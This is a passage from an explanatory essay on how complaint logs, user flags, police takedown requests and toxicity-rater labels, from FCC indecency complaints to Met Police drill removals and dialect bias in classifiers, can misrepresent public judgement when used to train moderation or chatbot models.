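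The FCC still turned down most complaints. Of the 14,000 it logged in 2002, it had dismissed 13,300 by the end of the year. In November 2004 it denied 48 complaints, from the Council and others, about the comedy *Coupling*. In January 2005 it denied 36 more from the Council, as TV Tech's *FCC Denies 36 TV Indecency Complaints* reports. The FCC's *Complaints by Parents Television Council Against Various Broadcast Licensees* (2005) deals with 21 of these. The material complained about included a line in *Friends* about "an invasive vaginal exam", a reference to dolphin sex in *Scrubs* and several uses of "dick" as an insult. The FCC found none of it explicit or sustained enough to be patently offensive.

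All 21 complaints were letters from the same Council official, unlike the hundreds of thousands of e-mails counted as complaints in the annual totals. The FCC denied them after comparing each programme with a standard that existed apart from the complaint, which shows that the Council could not get whatever it asked for. Training a chatbot directly on a log of complaints includes no such comparison unless the developer adds one.

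Mass complaints sometimes preceded large fines. In March 2006 the FCC proposed a record $3.6 million fine over the *Without a Trace* episode. According to Technology Liberation Front, the *Wall Street Journal* obtained the complaints and found that all but three appeared to be form letters from the Council. Only about 135 people, or 2 per cent of the complainants, had added a comment of their own. The complaints therefore gave the FCC almost no independent information about how viewers saw the scene. This doesn't show that the fine was wrong, since the scene might have failed the test however many people complained.

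Complaint totals may be better evidence of political strength. *Live or Die by FCC Indecency Complaints* (2010) argues that the complaint process lets political actors show how strong they are. A group that can produce 100,000 e-mails in a month can probably also produce letters to senators, so politicians have good reason to take notice. This would explain why the totals mattered in Congress even though they had no role in the legal test. Congress raised the maximum fines tenfold in 2006.

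The Supreme Court later set aside FCC orders made under the stricter policy because broadcasters had not had fair notice of the change, as Richard and Weinert (2013) describe in *Punting in the First Amendment's Red Zone*. The Court declined to decide whether the policy itself violated the right to free speech. Its decision does not show whether most viewers in 2004 wanted the stricter policy.

### One reporter and several hundred Facebook accounts

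In September 2014 Facebook told some drag performers that it would delete their profiles unless they verified their names. The San Francisco performers Sister Roma and Lil Miss Hot Mess led a protest. *Victory for drag queens in their fight against Facebook* (Huddleston, 2014) reports that a petition gathered more than 36,000 signatures. Facebook apologised on 1 October.

In the apology, Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, explained that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. Facebook was handling several hundred thousand such reports every week, and Cox wrote that 99 per cent of them concerned "bad actors doing bad things", such as impersonation, bullying and scams. "So we didn't notice the pattern," he added. The standard procedure was to ask the owner of a reported account for identification, such as a library card or a piece of mail. Filing a report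 took little effort, while each target had to produce documents or risk losing an account.

If 99 per cent of reports are right, a randomly chosen one is probably worth acting on. This rule fails when one reporter's mistakes are correlated, meaning that they share a cause and so occur together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook gets 300,000 reports a week, of which 3,000 are wrong. One person then adds 300 reports about drag performers, all wrong. The overall error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, which nobody would notice. If the company relied on the average, it would expect only about three of those 300 reports to be wrong.

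Checking a random sample would not have helped much, because only about one in 1,000 of that week's reports came from this person. Sorting the reports by sender makes the problem obvious. A reporter of average reliability would have only about a one in a thousand chance of making three or more mistakes in their first twenty reports. A reviewer who found three could hold back the rest of that person's reports for a closer look. The number of reports alone would not justify this, because someone who uncovers a network of fake accounts will also send hundreds of similar reports, nearly all of them correct.

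The average also doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Three hundred mistakes aimed at drag performers could drive much of a local scene off the site, while three thousand scattered over Facebook's almost 1.3 billion users would hardly affect any one community. The BBC's *Facebook apologises to drag queens over real name use* quotes a spokesman for the Transgender Law Center who said that judges, teachers, social workers and victims of abuse also had good reasons to use other names.

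It is debatable whether the reports were mistakes. Cox said that Facebook had never required legal names and that the spirit of the policy was to use "the authentic name they use in real life", which for Sister Roma was "Sister Roma". Under that reading the reports were wrong. But the person who made the reports may have thought that "fake" meant "not on your passport", and a demand for identification would have encouraged that idea. If so, the person accurately reported names that were not legal names, which Facebook's policy allowed.

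The 99 per cent figure also needs some caution, because it is the company's own and Cox did not say how Facebook arrived at it. If reviewers treated an account as fake whenever its owner failed to produce documents, some people with honest but unusual names would have counted as bad actors. A year later, in a letter to campaigners, Facebook's Alex Schultz (2015) wrote that people using names other than their own were eight times more likely to commit bullying or other abuse. That comparison came from a review of profiles that other users had reported. People are presumably quicker to report a false name when its owner has also been unpleasant to them, which would make false names look more dangerous than they are. The policy may well have prevented abuse, but figures drawn from reports can't show how much.

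### What Facebook changed

Cox promised better tools for verifying names, but a year later campaigners including the American Civil Liberties Union were still waiting for them. ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Commits to Changing Its Real Name Policy* says that the company had "failed to act" and that people were using accusations to silence vulnerable users. In October 2015, the campaigners wrote to Facebook and asked it, among other things, to require people who report others to support their claims with evidence.

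Facebook partly agreed. Osofsky and Gage (2015), in *Community Support FYI*, announced a US test that required people reporting a "fake name" to go through several steps and explain why they were reporting it. Users whose names were in question could describe any special circumstances. Facebook was also starting to give these users seven days' access to their accounts while they verified or changed their names, and it accepted a wider range of documents. But Osofsky and Gage wrote of the names policy itself, "We're firmly committed to this policy, and it is not changing."

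With the extra steps, each report took more effort, and someone who wanted to file several hundred would have had to give an explanation each time. But neither this announcement nor Schultz's letter mentions checking how often a reporter had been wrong. A patient person could still have worked through a list of drag performers, giving a plausible reason for each.

The campaign against the policy also involved a small minority. The 36,000 people who signed the petition were about 0.003 per cent of Facebook's users, and nobody had asked the rest. Facebook had other reasons to listen, including a rival network, Ello, which Huddleston says was receiving more than 30,000 membership requests an hour. The main difference between the petition and the original reports, which were several hundred clicks on "fake name", is that the protesters explained in public what was wrong, so others could check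 their objection.

### What a flag can express

The report button is one of several tools, usually called flags, that let users alert a platform to something they object to. In *What is a flag for?* (2016), the media scholars Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie argued that flags let users express very little. A flag can record that someone objected, and perhaps which category they picked from a menu, but little about how much they minded or why. It looks much the same whether someone flagged a video because it frightened them, because it broke a rule, or because they dislike the person who made it. Crawford and Gillespie also pointed out that platforms can cite flags to present their own decisions as responses to the community.

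They contrasted this with Wikipedia, where editors argue about disputed material on public pages, leaving a record of both sides. A flag usually disappears into the company's system, and other users have no matching button to say they see nothing wrong. Even when used honestly, a flagging system therefore collects disapproval much more readily than tolerance.

In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick described platforms as private governors of speech, with detailed rules, trained moderators to apply them and procedures for changing them. Flags mostly bring material to a moderator's attention. The company writes the rules and decides whether the material breaks them, and users have no vote on either. On this account, a flood of flags affects what moderators review more than it affects the rules themselves. But moderators have limited time, so people who flag a great deal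 can still get a rule enforced mainly against the people they dislike.

### The EU's rules for flaggers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has since set separate rules for people who flag badly and organisations that flag well.

Article 23 covers the first group. If a person or organisation frequently submits notices that are "manifestly unfounded", a platform must give a warning and then stop processing that sender's notices for a reasonable time. The platform must judge each case individually, considering both the number of unfounded notices and their share of all the sender's submissions. Facebook lacked a similar check in 2014, but Article 23 might not have applied to that case. The article covers notices of illegal content and complaints about a platform's decisions, and using a stage name on Facebook broke, at most, a company rule. A report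 that an outsider could plausibly believe would also be hard to call "manifestly" unfounded.

Under Article 22, national regulators can award "trusted flagger" status to organisations with expertise in recognising particular kinds of illegal content. Platforms must handle these organisations' notices first and without undue delay, but the platform still decides whether the content is illegal. Platforms had long run similar schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, which often chose flaggers by reputation.

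*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 official trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, copyright holders and a few public bodies such as financial supervisors. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports, and regulators can suspend or revoke their status. In May, the European Commission announced guidance on these safeguards and planned to adopt it in the second half of the year (*Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in mid-November.

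Expertise is a better reason than persistence to give a flagger priority, but an expert flagger can still repeat the same error across many notices. A copyright organisation that misunderstands an exception for parody will misjudge many parodies in the same way, and platforms will review all those notices first. The annual reports could help outsiders notice this if they show how often platforms rejected each flagger's notices.

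The main current dispute is about governments. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public social media posts about migration and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove illegal content or hand over information about users. A coalition of 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would then treat the agency's notices as orders in effect. The Commission's draft guidelines recommend separating the role of flagging content from that of ordering its removal. In one of their examples, a regulator refuses trusted flagger status to a public authority that can issue removal orders, because platforms might not know whether a message from it was a notice or an order. The Commission says its proposal respects this separation. Similar doubts arise when police ask a platform to take something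 down.

Regulators are also making reporting easier for ordinary users. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had four months to simplify its reporting tools in the EU. Users will reach them in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A long process mostly deters people who are only moderately upset, so shortening it should bring in a wider range of reporters. It will also help anyone who wants to report a list of several hundred accounts. Meta will keep reports of illegal content separate from reports of breaches of its own terms, and a complaint about a drag performer's name would normally fall into the second group.

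## Police requests to remove drill music

In January 2022, Instagram's owner, Meta, removed a song clip from the platform in response to a single e-mail from London's Metropolitan Police. No user had reported the clip. By contrast, the Parents Television Council's campaigns generated hundreds of thousands of e-mails to the FCC.

The song was "Secrets Not Safe" by the North London rapper Chinx (OS). It is an example of drill, a kind of rap popular in the UK, particularly among young Black people, in which performers describe local street conflicts in detail and boast about violence. An account that promoted British music, with fewer than 1,000 followers, had posted 21 seconds of the video to announce the track's release. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) gives the order of events. (The Board is a group of outside experts who review some of Meta's decisions. Its rulings on individual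 posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not.)

1. The police asked Meta to review everything that contained the track. They described gang violence and murders in London and warned that the song might lead to retaliation.
2. Specialist staff decided that the lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017 and amounted to a "veiled threat". They removed the post.
3. Hours later, the account's owner appealed. An ordinary reviewer, who had not seen the police's information, found that the post broke no rule and restored it.
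4. Eight days later, after a second police request, the specialists removed it again.

The appeal happened only because of a human error. Meta did not normally let users appeal against its specialists' decisions, since the appeals would go to ordinary reviewers who knew less about the case. Ordinary reviewers are also not allowed to apply the rule on veiled threats, so the one who handled this appeal could hardly have found a breach of it. The reviewer's verdict is therefore weak evidence that the clip was harmless.

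That rule requires two signals. The primary signal is in the post itself, such as a reference to past violence. The secondary signal is confirmation, from the target or someone with local knowledge, that the post could be threatening or lead to violence. In this case the police supplied both, because they pointed out the song and then said it was dangerous.

### How one decision spread

Meta's staff also removed 52 other posts of the track by hand, including Chinx's own. Meta gave his account a strike for that post, which took him over the limit, so it disabled the account. Six months later an automated process permanently deleted the account, although the Board was still considering the case.

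The staff then added the clip to a media-matching bank, a store of files that Meta's software compares with what people post. The software can delete copies or block them from being uploaded. By the end of August 2022 it had removed the clip another 112 times.

A reward model likewise applies raters' judgments to answers they never saw. In both cases, one early mistake can lead to hundreds more that nobody reviews individually.

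But a matching bank only recognises copies. If Chinx had recorded a new song about the same shooting, the software would not have flagged it. A model trained on this clip with the label "threat" would also apply what it had learned to the new song. It might have associated the label with the reference to a real shooting, with the slang, or with drill in general. One label would have little effect by itself, but several hundred, all on drill, could have much more. Mistakes in a bank are also easier to undo. The Board told Meta to remove the clip from the bank and restore the copies where possible, whereas deleting a label from a dataset doesn't change the model until the developer retrains it.

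The Board had already warned about these banks in an earlier case over a cartoon about the Colombian police. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* table, updated in June 2026, shows that the company agreed in part to reassess items whose removal users often appeal successfully, but declined to publish error rates. Because this check depends on appeals, it will miss mistakes that users cannot appeal.

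### The evidence on drill and violence

The police were responding to high levels of gun and knife violence in London, from which Black communities suffered disproportionately. In *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever*, Pritchard interviewed Michael Railton, who helped shape the removals policy before he left the force in 2022. Railton said the aim was "to turn down the temperature". He thought drill that names people, places or violent events can be used deliberately to cause trauma and shame, and that "hate is hate" whether someone raps it or puts it on a poster. The police also told VICE that the officers involved had worked in gang units and understood the slang.

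It is much less clear that drill causes violence. Meta cited a report by the think tank Policy Exchange, which linked about a quarter of London's gang murders to drill. Meta later acknowledged an open letter in which 49 criminologists, social scientists and professional organisations accused the report of "grave causation-correlation errors". If a quarter of the young men in London's gangs made or appeared in drill videos, about a quarter of gang murders would have some link to drill even if the music had no effect on anyone. Some songs may well have provoked an attack, but a count of murders linked to drill can't show how many the music caused.

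Railton admitted there was no clear way to measure whether removals reduced violence or did harm. He did not consider this a failing: "If you don't try, you are failing." His view has some merit. If each removal had a one in a thousand chance of preventing a killing, nobody could detect the benefit in any single case, but a thousand removals would save about one life. However, the real chance could be one in a million, or removals could make things worse. Taking a song down can draw attention to it, and it costs performers money. In 2020 YouTube removed Abra Cadabra's "On Deck" at the police's request just as it was reaching the UK Top 30. His team appealed without success and had to wait 30 days before trying again, and by then the song's chart campaign had stalled.

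### Why the Board overturned the removal

The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to the 2017 shooting, but it found no evidence that they made a credible threat five years later. Evidence might have included earlier lyrics that had led to violence, or a report from the target of feeling endangered. The Board therefore thought Meta should have given more weight to the conventions of drill, in which boasts about violence are part of the performance and help sell the music. Pritchard writes that Chinx knew being provocative would help him build an audience. This fits the Board's reading, although the police could reply that they were worried about the provocation itself.

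Meta had also misread the lyrics. It took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts understood them as "gun" and "shot". The experts' readings make the verse more violent, so these mistakes probably didn't cause the removal. But they suggest that Meta understood the song poorly and relied heavily on what the police said about it.

The Board added that the full track was still available on streaming services and that it had seen no evidence of any resulting violence. That point is weak, because a song could raise the risk of an attack without one happening. Meta and the Board disagreed mainly about what to do in cases of doubt. Meta said that it errs on the side of removing work that might contribute to violence. The Board objected that this approach could fall hardest on marginalised people and would give the police more leverage, since others can rarely check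 police claims.

The Board conceded that reasonable people might differ about this clip. Others cannot easily judge, because Meta refused to give the Board the police's requests, and the police showed the Board the first request only on condition that it keep the contents confidential.

### How many requests the police made

The Board also filed a freedom of information request to find out how often the police did this. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies to review or remove music. All of them concerned drill, and they led to 879 removals. Meta's platforms received 28 of the requests, which led to 24 removals.

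The police supplied these corrected figures in January 2023. The Board put them in a note above its decision, but the text of the decision still has the earlier, wrong figures of 286 requests and 255 removals overall, and 21 requests and 14 removals for Meta. The correction lowers the share of requests that Meta turned down from a third to one in seven.

A high removal rate does not show that the requests were justified. The companies may have checked each one carefully and agreed, or just trusted the police. The Board thought the one removal it examined closely was a mistake, but Meta had referred that case because it was difficult, so it may not be typical.

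The Board said that such an intensive focus on one genre raised "serious concerns of potential over-policing". The police could reply that drill follows live local conflicts unusually closely. A fair test would compare how often the police reported drill and equally provocative songs in other genres. Data on ethnicity can't settle this either. The Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no* (2025) covers Project Alpha, the Home Office-funded unit that makes the requests. Of the 6,070 entries since February 2023 in which its officers had recorded someone's ethnicity, 58 per cent were for Black people, who make up about 13.5 per cent of London's population. But the unit also does other work, and the violence it is trying to prevent affects Black Londoners disproportionately.

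The same document gives yearly figures for drill and rap videos that the police asked YouTube to remove. They rose from 101 in the year to March 2021 to 367 in the year to March 2023, then fell to 292 the next year and 68 in the last nine months of 2024. YouTube removed all 68. Pritchard, using an earlier police disclosure, reports far higher numbers, including 1,825 requests in 2022. The police may have counted different things each time, but neither source explains the gap.

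### Advantages the police had over other complainants

An ordinary user can object to a song through the report button, but the police wrote to Meta directly, and their request went to a specialist team. Meta told the Board that a requester's identity does not directly affect how urgently it treats a request, but that the context supplied with the request does. The police have information about gangs that few others can provide or check. They also didn't have to prove much. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence* that it typically doesn't ask anyone, including state bodies, for evidence to support a report.

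Meta notified the account's owner of both removals but did not mention the police. Chinx learned of the Board's ruling when his manager rang to say that the BBC wanted an interview. Meta reviewed an ordinary user's appeal only by mistake, and reversed the result after a second police request. The police can contest refusals, and under a Metropolitan Police procedure from June 2025, officers consider an appeal whenever a platform declines to remove something.

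According to the same procedure, the material is usually legal and the police have no power to enforce its removal. They instead ask the platform to apply its own rules, which can have much the same effect without involving a court. Meta denies that it simply defers to the police. In LBC's *Meta told to reinstate drill music video posts* (2022), a spokesperson said the company acts only if content breaks its policies or local law. In this case, though, the police's opinion was part of the evidence that the clip broke Meta's policy.

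The authorities also had power over Chinx outside Instagram. He had left prison in October 2021 after serving four years of an eight-year sentence for a firearms offence. After he confirmed that he was the masked rapper in the videos, new licence conditions required him to tell the police and probation service within 24 hours about any music he released and to supply the lyrics. If he broke them, he could go back to prison. "It's not fair, but I can't blame anyone," he told Pritchard.

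Nobody knows what the wider public thought of the clip. The lack of user reports is weak evidence of their views, because the account had so few followers. Project Alpha had held no public consultation by 2023, so even the neighbourhoods most affected by the violence and the policing had not had a formal say.

### Changes since the decision

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta's table lists four as complete. Meta agreed to recognise artistic expression in its statement of values, to explain the two signals publicly and to preserve accounts involved in open Board cases. It also agreed, in part, to let users appeal its specialists' decisions to the Board, which is probably the most useful of the four changes. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*, updated in February 2025, says the company created a route for these appeals in 2023. In August 2024, more than 200,000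 decisions were eligible, and Meta issued the reference number needed for an appeal in nearly every case. Users appealed just over 220 of these decisions, about one in 900. Many of the other users may have accepted the decision, but some may not have noticed the option or thought it worth the effort.

Meta has made less progress on the requests themselves. It is still working on a standard way for state bodies to submit them. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it had partly carried out the recommendation to publish figures on such requests and closed it, but the table from June 2026 still lists it as in progress. Meta pointed to its reports on the EU and Türkiye, which do not cover the Metropolitan Police.

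The remaining recommendation was that Meta check regularly for bias. In January 2023 it promised to develop a process for re-reviewing a random sample of government requests. Three years later it was still "assessing feasibility", and its update described data on content restricted under local law. That data would not include "Secrets Not Safe", because the police never alleged that the clip broke the law.

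After a review in 2023/24, the police referral team at Project Alpha stopped searching for content and now assesses only what other officers send it. The team checks the material against the platform's rules, and a sergeant reviews each request before it goes out. The review took into account the new Online Safety Act, a fall in the amount of music that officers considered harmful, and whether the old approach was proportionate. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the drop in requests to YouTube.

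A related dispute concerns the use of drill lyrics as evidence in court. Police Oracle's *Met defend use of drill rap lyrics in criminal trials* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the police defended the practice against a campaign to restrict it by law. The College of Policing's *Analysing gang-related music linked to serious violence* describes a police evaluation of requests for gang evidence and drill translations, which includes checking for racial and age disparities. A six-month period of data collection began in February 2026. The evaluation covers material intended for trials, so it will not show whether police requests to platforms are biased.

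## Raters who label speech as toxic

Unlike the Parents Television Council and the Metropolitan Police, raters who label posts for a toxicity classifier don't choose what to object to. A developer gives them a list of posts and pays them to label each one, so they also record when they see nothing wrong, and nobody can submit the same objection several hundred times. This removes the main weaknesses of a complaint log, but it doesn't settle what the raters know about the speech they are judging or what the developer does when raters disagree.

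A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely it is to be abusive or offensive. Platforms use such scores to hide comments or to decide which posts a human moderator should see first. Developers usually build one as follows:

1. They collect posts, often by searching for words that are common in abuse.
2. Raters label the posts, typically three to five raters for each one.
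3. The developers merge these labels into one, usually by majority vote.
4. They train a model to predict the merged label from the text.

A rater who labels a post "toxic" sanctions its writer, who never hears about it. The label also helps train a classifier, which can affect what happens to thousands of other people's posts.

### How a split vote becomes a certain label

Suppose two of three raters call a post toxic and the third calls it harmless. Majority vote labels the post toxic, recorded as a 1 in the training data. If the classifier gives the post a probability p of being toxic, the training penalty is −ln(p). The penalty is 0.41 at p = 2/3, the share of raters who called the post toxic. It falls to 0.05 at p = 0.95 and reaches zero only at p = 1. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards certainty that the post is toxic, even though one of the three raters disagreed.

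The developer could store the share of votes instead. The penalty would then be −(2/3)ln(p) − (1/3)ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3.

Even across thousands of posts, majority vote gives dissenters a smaller share of the labels a classifier learns from than their share of the raters. Suppose 90 per cent of potential raters think a certain greeting is abusive, and 10 per cent know that it is friendly. A panel of three will label it harmless only if at least two of them know this, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. Majority vote can likewise hide an insult that only a tenth of people recognise.

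### Posts in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Some of its everyday expressions look like abuse to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95 per cent toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6 per cent.

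To find out whether the labels were part of the problem, the researchers examined two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. Raters had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the first collection into hate speech, offensive and neither, and about 100,000 in the second into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data about race. Tweets that were more likely to be in AAE were also more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

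This might only mean that the AAE tweets in these collections were ruder. So the researchers trained a classifier on each collection, looked at its errors, and then ran both classifiers on tweets from elsewhere.

| What the researchers measured | AAE or Black authors | White-aligned English or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets wrongly classified as offensive (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
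| Tweets wrongly classified as abusive (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", other tweets, by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", other tweets, by dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability of "offensive", other tweets, by author's stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% |

The figures for other tweets show bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, which the researchers assumed but did not test. The error rates don't depend on that assumption. They cover tweets that the raters had not called offensive or abusive, so the classifiers flagged AAE tweets that the raters had not.

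The way the tweets were chosen probably contributed. The first classifier was right about 94.3 per cent of the AAE tweets, yet it wrongly flagged almost half of those that raters had not called offensive. This is possible only if raters had labelled at least 88 per cent of the AAE tweets offensive. The collection started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, which is a poor way to find ordinary conversation in AAE. A classifier trained on few harmless AAE tweets can score well by treating the dialect itself as evidence of offensiveness.

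This problem was more extreme in another popular collection, where a single user had written 99 per cent of the racist tweets. A classifier trained on it might learn that person's style as much as it learned to recognise racism. Sap and colleagues put their results for that collection in an appendix and advised caution.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). All five tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard American English.

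### What the raters knew and believed

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race changed raters' judgements. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some raters saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and others saw the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet said that 42.5 per cent of the AAE tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 per cent among raters who knew the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those who knew the likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet were personally offended by 26.9 per cent of the AAE tweets, compared with 18.0 per cent for those who knew the likely race. Knowing the dialect did not significantly change whether raters were personally offended.

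The raters may have been correcting a misunderstanding, but they may also have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the second and third conditions, the researchers told them outright that certain words are harmless in AAE or among Black speakers. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either way, the tweets had not changed, so the "offensive" labels depended partly on what the developer told the raters.

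Prejudice among raters is another possible cause. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the hostile posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). For the AAE posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. None of the attitudes was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts, and white and Black raters did not differ significantly either.

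The researchers had picked AAE posts without swearing, so raters had little to misread. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, they allowed swearing and reclaimed slurs (insults now used among the people they once targeted). Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The raters' race again made no detectable difference, but only about 35 of them were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

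Racist beliefs thus do much more to explain why raters overlook hostility to Black people than why they penalise AAE. Unfamiliarity with the dialect seems to explain the penalty better, but it can't be the only cause if Black raters, who are presumably more familiar with AAE on average, give similar ratings.

The same study looked for signs of raters' attitudes in Perspective's scores. On the posts hostile to Black people, these scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). One would expect this pattern if the classifier had inherited some raters' attitudes. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. They also did not know the attitudes of the raters whose labels had trained Perspective.

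### Drag performers' tweets

In 2014, one person reported hundreds of drag performers' accounts to Facebook. Automated scoring has also worked against drag performers. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that are conventionally offensive but had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech. One such practice is what linguists call "mock impoliteness", in which people trade friendly insults, partly to help one another cope with real hostility.

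This striking comparison relies on a score for offensive wording, which is a poor measure of harm in either group. A white nationalist, for example, can argue politely for expelling a minority from the country. It is also unclear whether the machine was more at fault than the raters. According to Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper, the raters whose labels trained Perspective saw only the text. Someone who sees a single insult between two people they don't know cannot tell whether the two are friends.

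A later test shows that classifiers have more trouble with reclaimed slurs than with swearing in general. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount how four classifiers did on HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021. All four handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, but they were right about harmless uses of reclaimed slurs only about 18 to 40 per cent of the time. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, a developer could fix part of the problem by collecting different posts, without changing the raters.

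Hiring more LGBTQ raters might have mixed effects. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ participants were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic. These raters might recognise drag humour but still want stricter moderation overall.

### When raters disagree

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo studied what happens to disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. On 405 (42.6 per cent) of the 950 disputed posts set aside for testing, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

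The researchers trained three classifiers. One learned the majority labels and another learned each label's share of the votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs. The first two were right on about 80 per cent of the posts where raters had agreed and about 58 per cent of the disputed ones. The third was right on 83 per cent of the agreed posts and 55 per cent of the disputed ones.

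That drop is less alarming than it looks, because a classifier is counted as right only when it matches the majority label, and when a vote splits two to one, the raters themselves match that label only two thirds of the time. The classifiers' confidence is more worrying. When the majority-label classifier got a post on the border between hate speech and offensiveness wrong, its average confidence was 71 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the one trained on vote shares and 50 per cent for the one with separate outputs. Keeping the raters' disagreement in the training data made the classifiers less confident, but no more accurate by this measure.

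Some of this disagreement may be error, because raters get tired or misread posts. HateXplain provides some evidence on this because its raters highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 58 per cent of the pairs who labelled a borderline post differently, at least half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both. These raters seem to have noticed much the same thing but applied different thresholds. Muhumuza and colleagues caution, however, that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences of threshold from noise, because a split of two to one could mean that one person misread the post. HateXplain also has no record of the raters' backgrounds, so the "minority" in the paper's title means whoever lost the vote, who may or may not belong to a minority in society. Without that record, the researchers could not test jury learning, which lets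 developers decide how much weight to give raters from different groups.

DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, comes closer to what such a test needs. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of recorded age, gender and ethnicity each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Error is certainly common, since the researchers dropped 19 of the raters (about 15 per cent) for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

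Disagreement remained high among the other 104 raters. They rated conversations safe just over 60 per cent of the time and unsafe 33 per cent of the time, and were unsure 6 per cent of the time. If a third of raters find a particular conversation unsafe, a random panel of three will label it unsafe by majority vote about 26 per cent of the time. With panels of the usual size, the label would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

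Raters within the same group in DICES often disagreed. On two measures of agreement, white raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and multiracial raters agreed less. On a third, a standard reliability statistic, Latino raters agreed most. Such statistics usually correct for agreement by chance, which may be why the ranking changed. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some rater characteristics influence judgments of safety more than others, but they acknowledge that even with this many raters, telling sincere differences from error takes more work.

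The researchers also compared the crowd with in-house experts, who write the guidelines for raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of the conversations, or about 119 of the 350. In about 105 of these, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". A company that trained on the experts' labels would get a noticeably stricter chatbot than one that trained on the crowd's, and this gap has nothing to do with the crowd's ethnic make-up.

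Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an estimate that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements between raters in two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples. The share due to error could be quite different for toxicity, since raters of chatbot answers also disagree about things like length and tone.

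Even where error is common, it calls for a different remedy. Adding raters tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that most raters share. In the example, a panel of three labels the friendly greeting toxic 97 per cent of the time, and a larger panel drawn from the same people would do so even more often.

Raters from the group concerned disagree among themselves, which is a good reason not to treat any one of them as a spokesperson. Their disagreement also weakens the case for recruiting raters by identity alone, which already looked doubtful because Black and white raters gave AAE posts similar ratings. But it doesn't justify the majority's label of "certainly offensive", which also misrepresents Black raters if they are divided over whether a post is offensive.

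### Current moderation models

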